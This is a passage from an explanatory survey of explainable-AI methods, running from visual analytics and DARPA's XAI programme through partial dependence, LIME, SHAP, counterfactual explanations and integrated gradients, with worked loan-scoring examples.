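By then the field had moved well beyond terrorism. Keim, Andrienko and colleagues (2008), in *Visual Analytics*, described the general problem as information overload, and expected the methods to be useful in finance, engineering and climate research as well as public safety. They also defined the field more narrowly, requiring both automated analysis and interactive displays, whereas much earlier visualisation had simply drawn the data. They wanted developers to find the best algorithm for a task, identify what it could not do, and design the display so that a person could do that part.

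One of their examples used GPS records of people's movements. The records overlap too much to read when plotted directly, so the software picks out the places where people stopped, and a clustering algorithm groups nearby stops into frequently visited places. Charts show how the visits are spread over the day and the week. A person is better than an algorithm at guessing what these places are. For instance, stops that cluster on weekday mornings might suggest a workplace.

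This division of labour makes the analyst depend on the algorithm. Designers of data displays had traditionally followed Ben Shneiderman's advice to show an overview first and let the user zoom in. Keim proposed that the software analyse the data first and then show what was important. There may be no alternative with very large data sets, but the analyst then starts from whatever the algorithm has picked out. If the clustering algorithm merges two places that should be separate, the map will show one place, and the analyst may have no reason to suspect a mistake.

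Keim and colleagues recognised this kind of risk in 2008, warning that every picture favours one interpretation of the data over others. They also wrote that fully automated methods cannot communicate the knowledge they contain, and that people need to examine those methods when the resulting decisions are wrong. This is close to the case for explainable AI, and it came eight years before DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, asked for proposals on the subject. But it was only a remark in an introduction, and the examples that followed were about movement data and air traffic.

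### Turning the displays on the models

A few researchers had drawn pictures of neural networks earlier, in papers from 1992 and 2001. In 2005, the year of the PNNL agenda, Tzeng and Ma's *Opening the Black Box* presented a diagram of a small network that decided whether each point in a head scan was part of the brain. The diagram showed the network's units and the connections between them, with thicker lines for the more important ones. It showed that the network had relied mostly on position for one point outside the brain, and for a point inside the brain had relied on every input except a measure of how sharply the scan's values changed there. The diagram was readable for a few dozen units, but with many more, the lines ran together.

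Twelve years later, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2017) surveyed this kind of work in *Towards better analysis of machine learning models*. They complained that most users treated models as black boxes and that developers improved them largely by trial and error. They sorted the new tools into those that helped a person understand how a model works, those that helped diagnose why training had failed or produced a poor model, and those that let a person refine the model. Most of the tools were for machine-learning experts and a few were for business professionals, whereas PNNL had written its agenda for intelligence analysts.

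*Visual Analytics in Deep Learning* (Hohman, Kahng and colleagues, 2018) gives a better idea of how sudden the change was. It lists 38 representative works on visualising deep neural networks. Apart from Tzeng and Ma's paper, none was older than 2014. Three dated from 2014, four from 2015, nine from 2016 and fifteen from 2017. Some of this growth must reflect the growth of deep learning, which gave people many more networks to look at. The survey covered only neural networks, so it would miss earlier work on other models.

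The 2018 list includes work from two research communities. Visualisation researchers built interactive tools, while AI researchers mostly developed algorithms that produced static images, such as heatmaps. Hohman and colleagues note that people often credit a 2014 paper by Zeiler and Fergus with making visualisation popular among AI researchers. Their method traced a network's internal features back to the pixels of an image. Neither community had much evidence that its work helped anyone. Visualisation researchers commonly demonstrated their tools on example cases, and only some then tested them with users. Most of the AI papers included no user studies.

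### DARPA's explainable AI programme

DARPA's programme was partly meant to supply that evidence. The agency conceived it in 2015, when deep learning was advancing quickly and researchers had only begun trying to explain it. DARPA spent a year consulting researchers, asked for proposals in August 2016 and ran the programme from May 2017 to 2021. Liu and colleagues cited it as a sign that their own subject was growing.

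The programme's plans brought the two histories together. David Gunning, who created the programme, was on assignment to DARPA from PNNL, the laboratory behind the visual analytics agenda. His presentation for potential applicants, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), included a diagram of the programme's scope that named visual analytics and interactive machine learning alongside question-answering dialogues. The two fields now had a user in common, the intelligence analyst, though this does not prove that one grew out of the other. One of DARPA's two test areas involved an analyst searching a huge collection of images, video and text. Like the analyst of 2005, this analyst had too much data, but also had an algorithm that recommended items from it, often raised false alarms, and gave no reasons. The other test area involved an operator deciding when to send out an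 autonomous vehicle, such as a drone.

Gunning listed the questions that these users would want to ask a system, including why it made a decision, why it did not do something else, when it succeeds and fails, when to trust it, and how to correct its mistakes. MYCIN's commands addressed the first question and part of the second. But even a complete trace of one decision does not show an operator how often the system fails or in what conditions.

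Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019), describe three strategies for getting explanations without giving up much accuracy.

**Deep explanation** changes a neural network so that it learns features people can name, or adds a part that generates explanations. The Raytheon BBN team matched individual units in a network with concepts such as wheels and handlebars. The system could then justify the answer "bicycle" by listing the concepts it had detected. DARPA also considered training a second network to write explanations, much as networks write captions for photographs, without working out what the first network's features meant. Lipton had warned that such explanations could read well but misrepresent how the first network reached its answer.

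**Interpretable models** have a structure that people can follow. An early example was the Bayesian rule list, a list of if-then rules somewhat like MYCIN's, but learned from data instead of taken from an expert. A team at the University of Texas at Dallas worked on a family of models that includes decision trees, used them to recognise activities in cooking videos, and designed an interface for users to correct the model.

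In **model induction**, researchers treat any model as a black box, experiment with its inputs and outputs, and infer a simpler model that behaves in roughly the same way. LIME, introduced in 2016, is an example. In related work, a Texas A&M team trained simple models to mimic deep ones and used the simple models for explanations. These explanations are post hoc, so their quality is limited by how closely the simple model matches the original.

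Eleven teams developed systems. Three worked on both test areas, five only on data analysis and three only on autonomous systems. Gunning's presentation had suggested budgets of $800,000 to $2 million a year for each team, or about $9 million to $22 million a year for all eleven. A twelfth team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation. The Naval Research Laboratory was the evaluator.

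### How DARPA tested explanations, and what it learned

DARPA's planners decided that no automatic measure of an explanation would do, and that teams had to test explanations on people. The plan included four conditions for these experiments:

- People use the system with its explanations switched off.
- People use the same system with an explanation for every decision.
- People get only part of each explanation.
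- People use a leading system that cannot explain itself.

Comparing people with and without explanations on the same system isolates the effect of the explanations, because the model's accuracy is identical. The partial explanations help show which parts matter. The leading unexplainable system is included because a team might have made its model explainable by making it less accurate. Even a large benefit from the explanations might then only bring users back to where they would have been with a better model.

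The evaluators distinguished several things that an explanation might improve: users' satisfaction, their ability to predict what the system would do, their performance on the task, and their sense of when to rely on the system. Improving one doesn't necessarily improve the others, since a user can like an explanation and still follow bad advice.

The psychology team was originally assigned to summarise existing theories of explanation, turn them into a computational model, and check the model against the other teams' results. The model was meant to predict how good and how effective an explanation would be. In a 2021 retrospective in the journal Applied AI Letters, Gunning and three colleagues from the programme conceded that this had been "a bridge too far". The psychologists produced a descriptive model instead. It says that an explanation changes the user's mental picture of the system,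 which affects how well the user performs and whether the user trusts the system appropriately. This model was useful for deciding what to measure, but it could not predict whether an explanation would work, so developers still had to try explanations out on people.

DARPA had also planned to test the systems on a common set of problems, but instead let the teams explore a wider range. This probably taught them more about where explanations could be used, but made it harder to tell which of the three strategies worked best. The Naval Research Laboratory developed a system for scoring how well the teams designed their user studies, including their choice of task, users and hypothesis, so a high score did not show that a team's explanations had helped.

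About 12,700 people took part in the studies. A researcher guided about 1,900 of them through the experiment, in person or by video call. The other 10,800 worked alone, many presumably on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. These are large numbers for a field that had run few user studies. However, most participants were probably not intelligence analysts or drone operators, and people paid a little to do an unfamiliar task may use explanations differently from professionals who are responsible for the outcome.

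Gunning and his colleagues became less sure that accuracy and explainability conflict. The programme had started by assuming that they do, and illustrated this with a graph it labelled "notional", meaning that it was a sketch and didn't plot measurements. By 2021 they had seen cases in which training a system to produce explanations also improved its performance. They suggested that the explanations gave the system extra information to learn from, but added that performance might not always improve and that researchers still had to find out when it does.

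They also concluded that no single kind of explanation suits everyone, and thought a system that could adjust to its audience was still far off. The Stanford group had run into much the same problem with MYCIN around 1980.

A team at the University of California, Berkeley, found that people trusted a system more when it could take advice from them, beyond any effect of its explanations. Gunning and his colleagues found this result intriguing and expected such systems to be important for closer work between people and AI. But DARPA's aim had been appropriate trust, so a rise in trust counts as progress only if the system deserves the extra trust.

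## How can a prediction be explained without opening the model?

Model-agnostic methods, including the model induction that DARPA funded, work even when a model's internals are secret, if its owner allows queries. Deciding which inputs to try is the hard part.

A hypothetical lender uses a model to estimate the probability that an applicant will default, based only on income and debt. The lender refuses anyone who scores above 0.45. One applicant, with a low income and large debts, scores 0.80.

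### Partial dependence

Partial dependence, which the statistician Jerome Friedman introduced in 2001, shows how the average prediction changes as one feature changes. To get the value for an income of £20,000, the analyst takes the records of all n customers, overwrites every income with £20,000, leaves the debts alone, and averages the model's predictions for the altered records. Doing the same for other incomes produces a curve:

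PD(x) = (1/n) × Σᵢ f(x, dᵢ)

Here f is the model, x is the income under test, and dᵢ is customer i's own debt.

The averaging goes wrong when features are correlated. Suppose nearly all customers with large mortgages also have high incomes. The £20,000 point on the curve then includes predictions for people who earn £20,000 and owe £500,000. The training data contained nobody like that, so those predictions are unreliable, but the average gives them the same weight as any others.

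Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, tested partial dependence on artificial data with a known answer. The 200 records had two almost equal features, x₁ and x₂, and the outcome was exactly x₁ + x₂², so the true effect of x₁ is a straight line. Apley trained a decision tree with 100 end points on the data, and its partial dependence curve was much too high near x₁ = 0.2. Real records with x₁ near 0.2 also have x₂ near 0.2, but the curve averages predictions for altered records, in which x₁ is set to 0.2 and x₂ may be, say, 0.9. The correct value for that record is 0.2 + 0.81 = 1.01. The tree has no data nearby, so it may instead predict about 1.71, the value for records where both features are 0.9.

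Apley then trained neural networks on 50 new data sets of the same kind. Many of the partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to be useful, and they varied widely between data sets.

Averaging only over real records with x₁ near 0.2 avoids the impossible combinations, but it mixes the two features' effects. A curve built this way rises by about 1.47 between x₁ = 0.2 and x₁ = 0.9. Only 0.7 of that 1.47 comes from x₁, and the rest comes from x₂, which rises too.

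Apley's solution, accumulated local effects, divides the range of x₁ into short intervals. For each record in an interval, the analyst runs the model twice, with x₁ at the top and at the bottom of the interval and everything else unchanged, and takes the difference. Since x₂ is the same in both runs, its contribution cancels out. The analyst averages the differences within each interval and adds up the averages from left to right. In Apley's tests, the resulting curves were close to the true effects. The method also needs only two queries per record, however many intervals there are, while partial dependence needs one query per record for every point on the curve. For the 30,162 people in a census data set that Apley also used, a 50-point partial dependence curve would take about 1.5 million queries, and accumulated local effects would take about 60,000.

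Any average can hide opposite effects. If the model multiplies two features that are each as often negative as positive, raising x₁ raises the prediction for half the records and lowers it for the other half, and partial dependence is a flat line at zero. Individual conditional expectation plots, which *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) describes as a refinement of partial dependence, reveal the two groups by drawing a separate line for each record. If the features are positively correlated, accumulated local effects give a U-shaped curve in this example, which is not obviously better. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) warns that these curves can be unintuitive for simple linear models with interactions.

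Breiman's shuffling test has the same weakness as partial dependence, since shuffling one of two correlated features also creates unrealistic records. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) therefore proposes ranking features by their accumulated local effects.

### LIME

These curves describe the lender's customers in general but do not explain why one applicant scored 0.80. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) finds which parts of one input mattered to one prediction. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) bases the method on the idea that a complicated model may behave simply near a single case, so a small linear model can imitate it there.

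To explain the label a network gives a photograph, LIME divides the photograph into patches of similar pixels. It makes thousands of copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out, and runs the network on each copy. It then fits a linear model that predicts the network's output based on which patches are visible, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The patches with the largest coefficients are the explanation. For text, LIME deletes words instead of greying out patches.

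Formally, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), where L = Σ πₓ(z) × [f(z) − g(z′)]²

In this formula, f is the black-box model, z is an altered copy of the input x, and z′ is a list of ones and zeros recording which parts of x remain in z. L is the squared error of the imitation, with each copy weighted by its closeness to x. The weight is πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is the distance between x and z, and σ, the kernel width, sets the size of the neighbourhood. A copy at distance σ has a weight of 0.37, and one at twice that distance has a weight of 0.02. Ω penalises complexity, though in practice the user sets a maximum number of features, such as ten.

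In 2016, explaining one prediction by a random forest of 1,000 trees took under three seconds on a laptop, using 5,000 altered copies of the input. Explaining one image prediction by Google's Inception network took about ten minutes.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether LIME's explanations were faithful by applying it to readable models that used at most ten features for any prediction, so the right answer was known. LIME found more than 90% of those features on average. This is a fair test of whether the method works at all, but a model that uses so few features is easier to explain than a large network.

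A classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism was right on 94% of held-back posts. LIME's explanation of one prediction listed words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. The classifier was right on only 57.3% of web pages about the two subjects. A version trained without many of these clues scored 88.6% on the held-back posts and 69.0% on the web pages. Online workers with no training in machine learning were good at picking the better classifier after seeing explanations of both. They also did well with explanations from a cruder method that removed the most influential words one by one, though LIME's worked better.

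### The husky and the wolf

In their best-known experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They used 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier labeled the animal a wolf whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

The researchers showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight of the predictions were correct, but the classifier had mislabeled a wolf without snow and a husky with snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, then answered again after seeing LIME's explanations of the same predictions.

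| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background as a possible clue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but the experiment had no comparison group. Some students might have noticed the snow from looking at the pictures a second time, particularly because the repeated questions suggested that something was wrong. The classifier also had one gross fault that shows up clearly as a patch of the image. The experiment didn't measure how often LIME would find a subtler fault, or whether its explanations would make people distrust a good classifier.

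Ribeiro and colleagues pointed out that the method cannot explain some behaviour. If a model calls every sepia-toned photograph "retro", no set of patches explains this, because the tone covers the whole image. If the model is highly non-linear even close to the original input, no linear imitation will be faithful.

### Why LIME's answers vary

Two runs of LIME on the same prediction can produce different explanations because LIME alters the copies at random. *ITL-LIME* (2025) measured how much the features selected by repeated runs overlapped, on a scale where 1 means the same features every time. Two lists of ten features with nine in common would score 0.82. For one deep neural network, standard LIME scored 0.79, two earlier variants scored 0.91 and 0.97, and the new method scored 1. The new method's score is partly due to its use of real records from the same data and a related data set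 instead of random alterations.

More samples reduce this kind of variation, but they don't help with the choice of neighbourhood. Suppose the lender's model gives the same risk for all incomes up to £32,000, and the risk falls steeply above that. For an applicant on £30,000, a narrow kernel gives income a coefficient near zero and a wide one gives it a large coefficient. Each describes the model reasonably over its own range, but the formula doesn't determine which range should matter to the applicant. *Regional Explanations* (2026) notes that the width is especially hard to choose when there are many features. It adds that LIME's usual sampling ignores the relationships between features, so LIME, like partial dependence, can depend on predictions for unrealistic cases. A developer can exploit this dependence to hide a model's behaviour.

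Several recent variants replace the linear imitation with a more flexible model. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) uses a non-linear one and reports significantly lower error than LIME on all its data sets and classifiers. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) uses a tree-like neural network. *ABLE* (2025) keeps to local models but builds them from adversarial pairs, which are similar inputs that the black box classifies differently. A closer imitation is usually harder to read, though, and can become too complex to understand without further explanation. Stability doesn't guarantee a good explanation. In the *ITL-LIME* comparison, one of the older variants also scored a perfect 1 for stability but imitated the model less closely than the new method.

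### SHAP and the Shapley value

Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP divides the gap between the average prediction and one applicant's prediction among the features, so the features' shares add up to that gap, whereas LIME's coefficients don't have to add up to any particular total. SHAP uses a formula that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings among players who earn different amounts in different combinations.

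For the lender, suppose the average score is 0.30. If the model knew only the applicant's income, the score would be 0.40. If it knew only the debt, the score would be 0.50. With both, it is 0.80. The features together add 0.50, but how much each one adds depends on which comes first:

| Order | Added by income | Added by debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10 | 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40 |
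| Debt, then income | 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 | 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20 |
| Average | **0.20** | **0.30** |

The averages are the Shapley values. In this explanation, income added 0.20 to the applicant's risk and debt added 0.30, raising it from the average of 0.30 to 0.80.

With more features, the calculation averages over every possible order. If F is the full set of features and v(S) is the score when the model knows only the features in the set S, then feature i gets

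φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With two features, each fraction is ½, as in the table.

Lundberg and Lee proved that this is the only way of giving each feature a score that satisfies three conditions:

- *Local accuracy*: the scores and the baseline add up to the prediction.
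- *Missingness*: a feature that is absent from the input gets a score of zero.
- *Consistency*: if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before in every combination, its score does not fall.

Game theorists usually state the conditions differently. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) lists four. Efficiency is the same as local accuracy. Symmetry means that two features that always add the same amount get equal scores. The dummy condition means that a feature that never adds anything gets a score of zero. Linearity means that if a model is the sum of two others, each feature's score is the sum of its scores in those two models.

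The proof is a large part of SHAP's appeal, since LIME's weights are rules of thumb. But its conditions describe a fair division, which can leave out what a reader most wants to know. In the loan example, low income and high debt are worse together than their separate effects suggest. Income alone adds 0.10, debt alone adds 0.20, and the combination adds another 0.20, which the Shapley values split equally. A second model might score the applicant 0.50 on income alone, 0.60 on debt alone and 0.80 on both. It has no such interaction, but its Shapley values are also 0.20 and 0.30. Although the SHAP explanation is the same for both models, replacing the applicant's debt with a random customer's would give an average score of 0.40 under the first, below the lender's limit, and 0.50 under the second, above it.

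Lundberg and Lee also tested whether SHAP agrees with people's intuitions. They described a sickness score that is 5 for a patient with either a fever or a cough, 2 for a patient with both, and 0 for a patient with neither. For a patient with both, each symptom's Shapley value is 1, the average of the 5 it adds if it comes first and the 3 it takes away if it comes second. The most common answer among 30 online participants agreed with SHAP much more closely than with LIME. This is evidence that people find the division natural, but weaker evidence that they would understand the model from it, since two scores of 1 don't show that losing the cough would raise the sickness score.

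### What does a missing feature look like?

Most models cannot run with an input left blank, so the analyst needs a way to calculate the 0.40 for "income known". *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) notes that a model is not a game by default, and the analyst has to turn it into one. Analysts usually fill in the missing debt with other customers' debts and average the predictions. The analyst can draw these debts from all customers, which gives marginal (or interventional) Shapley values, or only from customers with similar incomes, which gives conditional (or observational) ones.

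The two can disagree about whether a feature contributed to the score. Suppose the lender's model ignores debt, but debt follows income exactly. With marginal values, knowing the debt leaves the score at 0.30, so income gets the whole 0.50 increase and debt gets nothing. With conditional values, knowing the debt reveals the income and raises the score to 0.80, so income and debt get 0.25 each.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages but approximated them by treating the features as independent, which in effect gives marginal averages. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, considered this a mistake that could make explanations very wrong even for a linear model, and developed a way to estimate the conditional averages. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*,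 argued instead that dropping a feature means intervening on the model's input, so the marginal average is right. In their view, the SHAP software was correct because it used marginal averages rather than the conditional ones in its theory, and attempts to "improve" it were flawed.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) suggests that marginal and conditional values suit different purposes. Marginal values were better at identifying which inputs to alter to change a model's prediction. Conditional values found more of the genes behind a disease when the model was sparse, meaning that it used only one of several correlated genes.

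For the refused applicant, the marginal version seems the better choice, because a notice that gives debt as the reason would be false if the model never used debt. But this version runs the model on other people's debts paired with this applicant's income, which can produce unrealistic combinations, as partial dependence does. The choice between versions is easy to miss. According to *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation* (2026), the popular software package shap estimates mainly marginal values, while the package shapr estimates conditional ones. Two analysts could therefore report different "SHAP values" for the same prediction without either making an error.

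### The cost of trying every combination

Two features have four subsets, 20 have about a million, and 101 have about 2.5 × 10³⁰. For each subset, the analyst has to average over many ways of filling in the missing features. Exact calculation is possible for some models, such as decision trees, but it requires knowing their structure, so the analyst has to estimate the values for a true black box.

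Lundberg and Lee's estimator, Kernel SHAP, is LIME with different weights. It queries the model on a sample of subsets and fits a linear model to the answers. They proved that the coefficients are exactly the Shapley values if the sample includes every subset and a subset with s of the M features has the weight

(M − 1) / [C(M, s) × s × (M − s)]

C(M, s) is the number of subsets of that size. With ten features, a subset of one feature has 70 times the weight of a subset of five, because a feature's effect is easiest to isolate when it is added to almost no other features or removed from an almost full set. With a smaller sample, the values vary from run to run, as LIME's do. The 2026 paper on sampling without replacement offers ways to estimate this variation, so an analyst can at least report a margin of error.

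*PolySHAP* (2026) makes the estimates considerably more accurate by adding interactions between features to Kernel SHAP's linear fit, but it requires a much larger calculation. Programmers had already found that estimates improved if they queried each subset together with its complement, meaning all the features the subset left out. Fumagalli and colleagues explained why this worked so well by proving that Shapley values depend only on the differences between such pairs. In the loan example, income's share is half of [(0.80 − 0.30) + (0.40 − 0.50)], which is 0.20. Raising both of the single-feature scores by 0.10 doesn't change this result, which is why the two models above had the same explanation.

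Their method, OddSHAP, fits only the part of the model's behaviour that affects these differences. The researchers compared it with ten other methods on eight problems. It was the most accurate on the four with 60 or more features, and other methods did better on the four smaller ones. On crime data with 101 features, OddSHAP's mean squared error was 0.13 after about 11,000 queries, compared with 0.75 for LeverageSHAP, an improved version of Kernel SHAP.

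Both methods choose their subsets without using the answers so far. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) uses each answer to help choose the next pair, the one that should most reduce the remaining uncertainty. It matched OddSHAP's accuracy with as few as half the queries. Choosing takes time, so the method is faster overall only when queries are slow. OddSHAP was faster when each query took a hundredth of a second, and ShapleyOG was faster when each took a tenth of a second or more. An earlier version needed 18 hours of computing to choose 2,048 queries for the crime data, and the new one needs less than a minute.

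All this brings the estimate closer to the exact Shapley value, but it doesn't help anyone choose between marginal and conditional values. If they choose the wrong one, a more precise estimate may make the mistake harder to notice.

### Counterfactual explanations

The applicant may want to know what would have led to a loan, rather than how the lender divides up the 0.80. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed answering with a counterfactual explanation, which describes the smallest change to the facts that would have changed the decision. In their example, a lender tells an applicant that the loan was refused because their income was £30,000, and that it would have been granted if their income had been £45,000.

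To find one, the software keeps the model fixed and adjusts the applicant's details x′ to minimise

λ × [f(x′) − y′]² + d(x, x′)

Here y′ is the score the applicant needs, so the first term penalises missing it. The second term is the distance from the applicant's real details x. The software raises λ step by step until the score is close enough to the target. Wachter and colleagues suggested measuring distance as

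d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, which is how far a typical customer is from the median. Dividing by it puts pounds and years on a common scale. Summing absolute rather than squared differences tends to produce answers that change only a few features, which makes them easier to explain.

The search takes little computation for neural networks because the software can use much the same procedure that trains them. That procedure requires the model's gradients (how the output responds to tiny changes in each input), so the lender may have to open the black box, though the applicant never does. For other models, the software can search using only queries to the model. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) cites an evolutionary method of this kind for credit scoring.

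A counterfactual contains much less information than a set of SHAP values, but it can be more useful. The CJEU's 2025 ruling suggested a similar kind of explanation. Rodríguez, the New York prisoner whose COMPAS questionnaire had a wrong answer, needed little more than a second run of the tool with that answer corrected.

### Can the applicant make the change?

The smallest change on the software's scale may not be the easiest one for a person to make. Suppose the typical deviation is £10,000 for income and £4,000 for debt, and that the applicant could reach a score of 0.45 by earning £15,000 more or by owing £8,000 less. Measured in typical deviations, these changes are 1.5 and 2.0, so the software recommends earning more. But the applicant may be able to pay off £8,000 in two years and have no prospect of a 50% pay rise. For this reason, Wachter and colleagues recommended giving several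 different counterfactuals.

Their experiment shows how much the explanation depends on the definition of distance. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, their entrance exam score and their race, and looked for changes that would bring each student to the average prediction. With ordinary squared distance, one student with a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3 needed a grade average of 8.4, which is impossible. After they rescaled the features by how much each varies, the same student needed a grade average of 2.9 and an exam score of 34.1.

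For Black students, the software also recommended becoming white. No student can act on that, but the recommendation showed that the network's prediction depended on race. However, a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is no evidence that race was irrelevant, because it describes only one of many ways to change the result.

Researchers now distinguish a counterfactual explanation from recourse, which is a change the person can make. At a minimum, the search for recourse must keep unalterable traits fixed, as *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?* (2026) does. Many methods also check that the new profile resembles real people in the data. According to the same paper, this check measures plausibility, not effort. Many real customers earn £45,000, but that doesn't make it easier for this applicant to earn that much.

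Acting to change one feature can also change others, but the definition holds all other features constant. Someone who changes jobs to earn more, for example, will have a shorter record with their employer, and a real lender's model may count that against them. To allow for this, the software would need information about how the features influence one another outside the model, which querying the model cannot provide.

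For images, the closest change is often useless as an explanation. A barely visible alteration to a few pixels can change a network's answer, and security researchers search for such alterations to fool networks. Wachter and colleagues noted that finding these alterations and finding counterfactuals involve essentially the same mathematics. They concluded that a counterfactual has to be a possible case as well as a close one, and that nobody yet knew how to guarantee this for images.

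The search has many possible end points, so different random starts can give different recommendations. A more serious problem is that the lender may have retrained its model by the time the applicant pays off the debt. Because of Breiman's Rashomon effect, a change that leads one model to approve the loan may not work with another that is just as accurate. *ElliCE* (Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova, 2026) looks for changes that work for a whole range of near-optimal models. Its proven guarantee covers every model within an approximation of that range, but not a model retrained on very different data. The safer change can never be smaller than the minimum for the current model, and will usually be larger.

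*Counterfactual Training* (2026) changes how the model is trained so that its counterfactuals are plausible and respect limits on what people can change. A lender could train its next model this way, but that would not help someone already refused a loan under the current one.

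## How is an explanation computed from inside a neural network?

LIME has to run a network on thousands of altered copies of an image to explain one prediction. A developer who has the network's weights can instead trace the calculation backwards once to get a map of the influential pixels.

### The plain gradient map

An explanation can be computed with backpropagation, the procedure already used to train the network. During training, the software works back from the output, layer by layer, to find how much the output would change if each weight changed slightly, and it uses the results to adjust the weights. The same calculation can continue past the first layer to the pixels. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used it in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* to show which pixels most affected a network's score for a class such as "dog".

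Their reasoning starts from a linear model, in which the pixels with the largest coefficients have the most influence. A deep network isn't linear, but very close to a particular image x₀ it behaves almost as if it were:

S(x) ≈ w · x + b, where w = ∂S/∂x at x₀

S is the score for the class, and w is the gradient, which has one number for each colour channel of each pixel. Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute value of each number, kept the largest of the three for each pixel, and displayed the result as an image.

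They entered the maps in a 2013 competition to draw boxes around objects in photographs. Their network had trained on the objects' names but not their positions. With five guesses per image, it failed on 46.4% of the test images, compared with 29.9% for the winning entry. The maps clearly contain information about where objects are, but that doesn't make them good explanations. For the classifier that recognised wolves by the snow, a faithful map would highlight the snow, not the wolf.

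Gradients also have a mathematical weakness, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrated with a network that has one input:

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

A network's output may rise from 0 to 1 as an input x goes from 0 to 1, and then stay at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so a gradient-based saliency map gives x no importance, even though the output would be 0 if x were 0. The gradient correctly shows that a tiny change in x would not affect the output, but a user who asks why the output is 1 wants to know what x contributed.

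The scores of large networks level off in the same way. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) plots a network's score for the correct class as a black image gradually brightens into a photograph. The score rises early and then barely changes, so the gradient at the finished photograph reflects little of the rise.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' solution is to add up the gradients along the whole route. The user picks a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. The software moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input x, and feature i gets the score

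IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

F is the network, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The integral is the feature's average gradient along the line between them, and the first factor is the feature's change in value from baseline to input.

In the example above, the baseline is 0 and the input is 2. The gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second half, so its average is ½. The score is 2 × ½ = 1, which is the whole rise in the output.

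With many features, the scores always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. SHAP's scores add up in a similar way. In practice, the software averages the gradient at 20 to 300 points along the line. The user can check that the scores add up to roughly F(x) − F(x′), and use more points if they don't.

Sundararajan and colleagues chose the method by listing conditions that a good attribution should meet, because they had found no experiment that could separate a bad explanation from a badly behaved model. One condition is that two networks with the same output for every input should get the same explanation, even if their internal calculations differ. Some rival methods violate this condition, but SHAP satisfies it, according to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023).

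In some cases, the conditions allow more than one answer. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of two numbers, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Along the straight line from the baseline to the input, the first number is always the smaller, so integrated gradients gives it the full score of 1 and the second number 0. Shapley values give each number ½. Sundararajan and colleagues admitted that preferring either answer seemed "somewhat subjective".

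The method helped find faults. In a network that predicted how molecules would act on a biological target, several atoms received identical scores even though their neighbours were different. A flaw in the network's design made it treat all atoms of the same type with the same kinds of bonds alike. A program that sorted questions by the type of answer they needed treated the word "charles" as evidence for a yes-or-no question.

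### Choosing the baseline

Choosing a baseline raises the same problem as handling a missing feature in SHAP. With a black baseline, any black pixel scores exactly zero because xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero, so the black parts of a killer whale can never appear important. In a medical model, a baseline of zero for every feature would include a blood sugar of zero, which is fatal, yet the method would give blood sugar no importance for a patient with that reading.

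*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* compares several alternative baselines. A blurred copy of the image removes detail without imposing one colour, but it gives more weight to pixels that differ sharply from their neighbours. Random noise can match some pixels by chance. Averaging over many baselines, which can be real images from the training data, reduces that problem, but the calculation then needs more samples to converge.

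To test the baselines, the researchers removed the highest-scoring pixels from 1,000 images and measured how far the network's score fell. Random noise, training images and blurring all did well. Blurring did especially well when the researchers also removed pixels by blurring them, which suggests that the results partly depend on how closely a baseline resembles the method of removal. The article does not choose a best baseline. For a patient's risk score, a baseline of other patients seems easier to defend than zeros, because it at least explains why this patient's risk differs from theirs.

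### Grad-CAM

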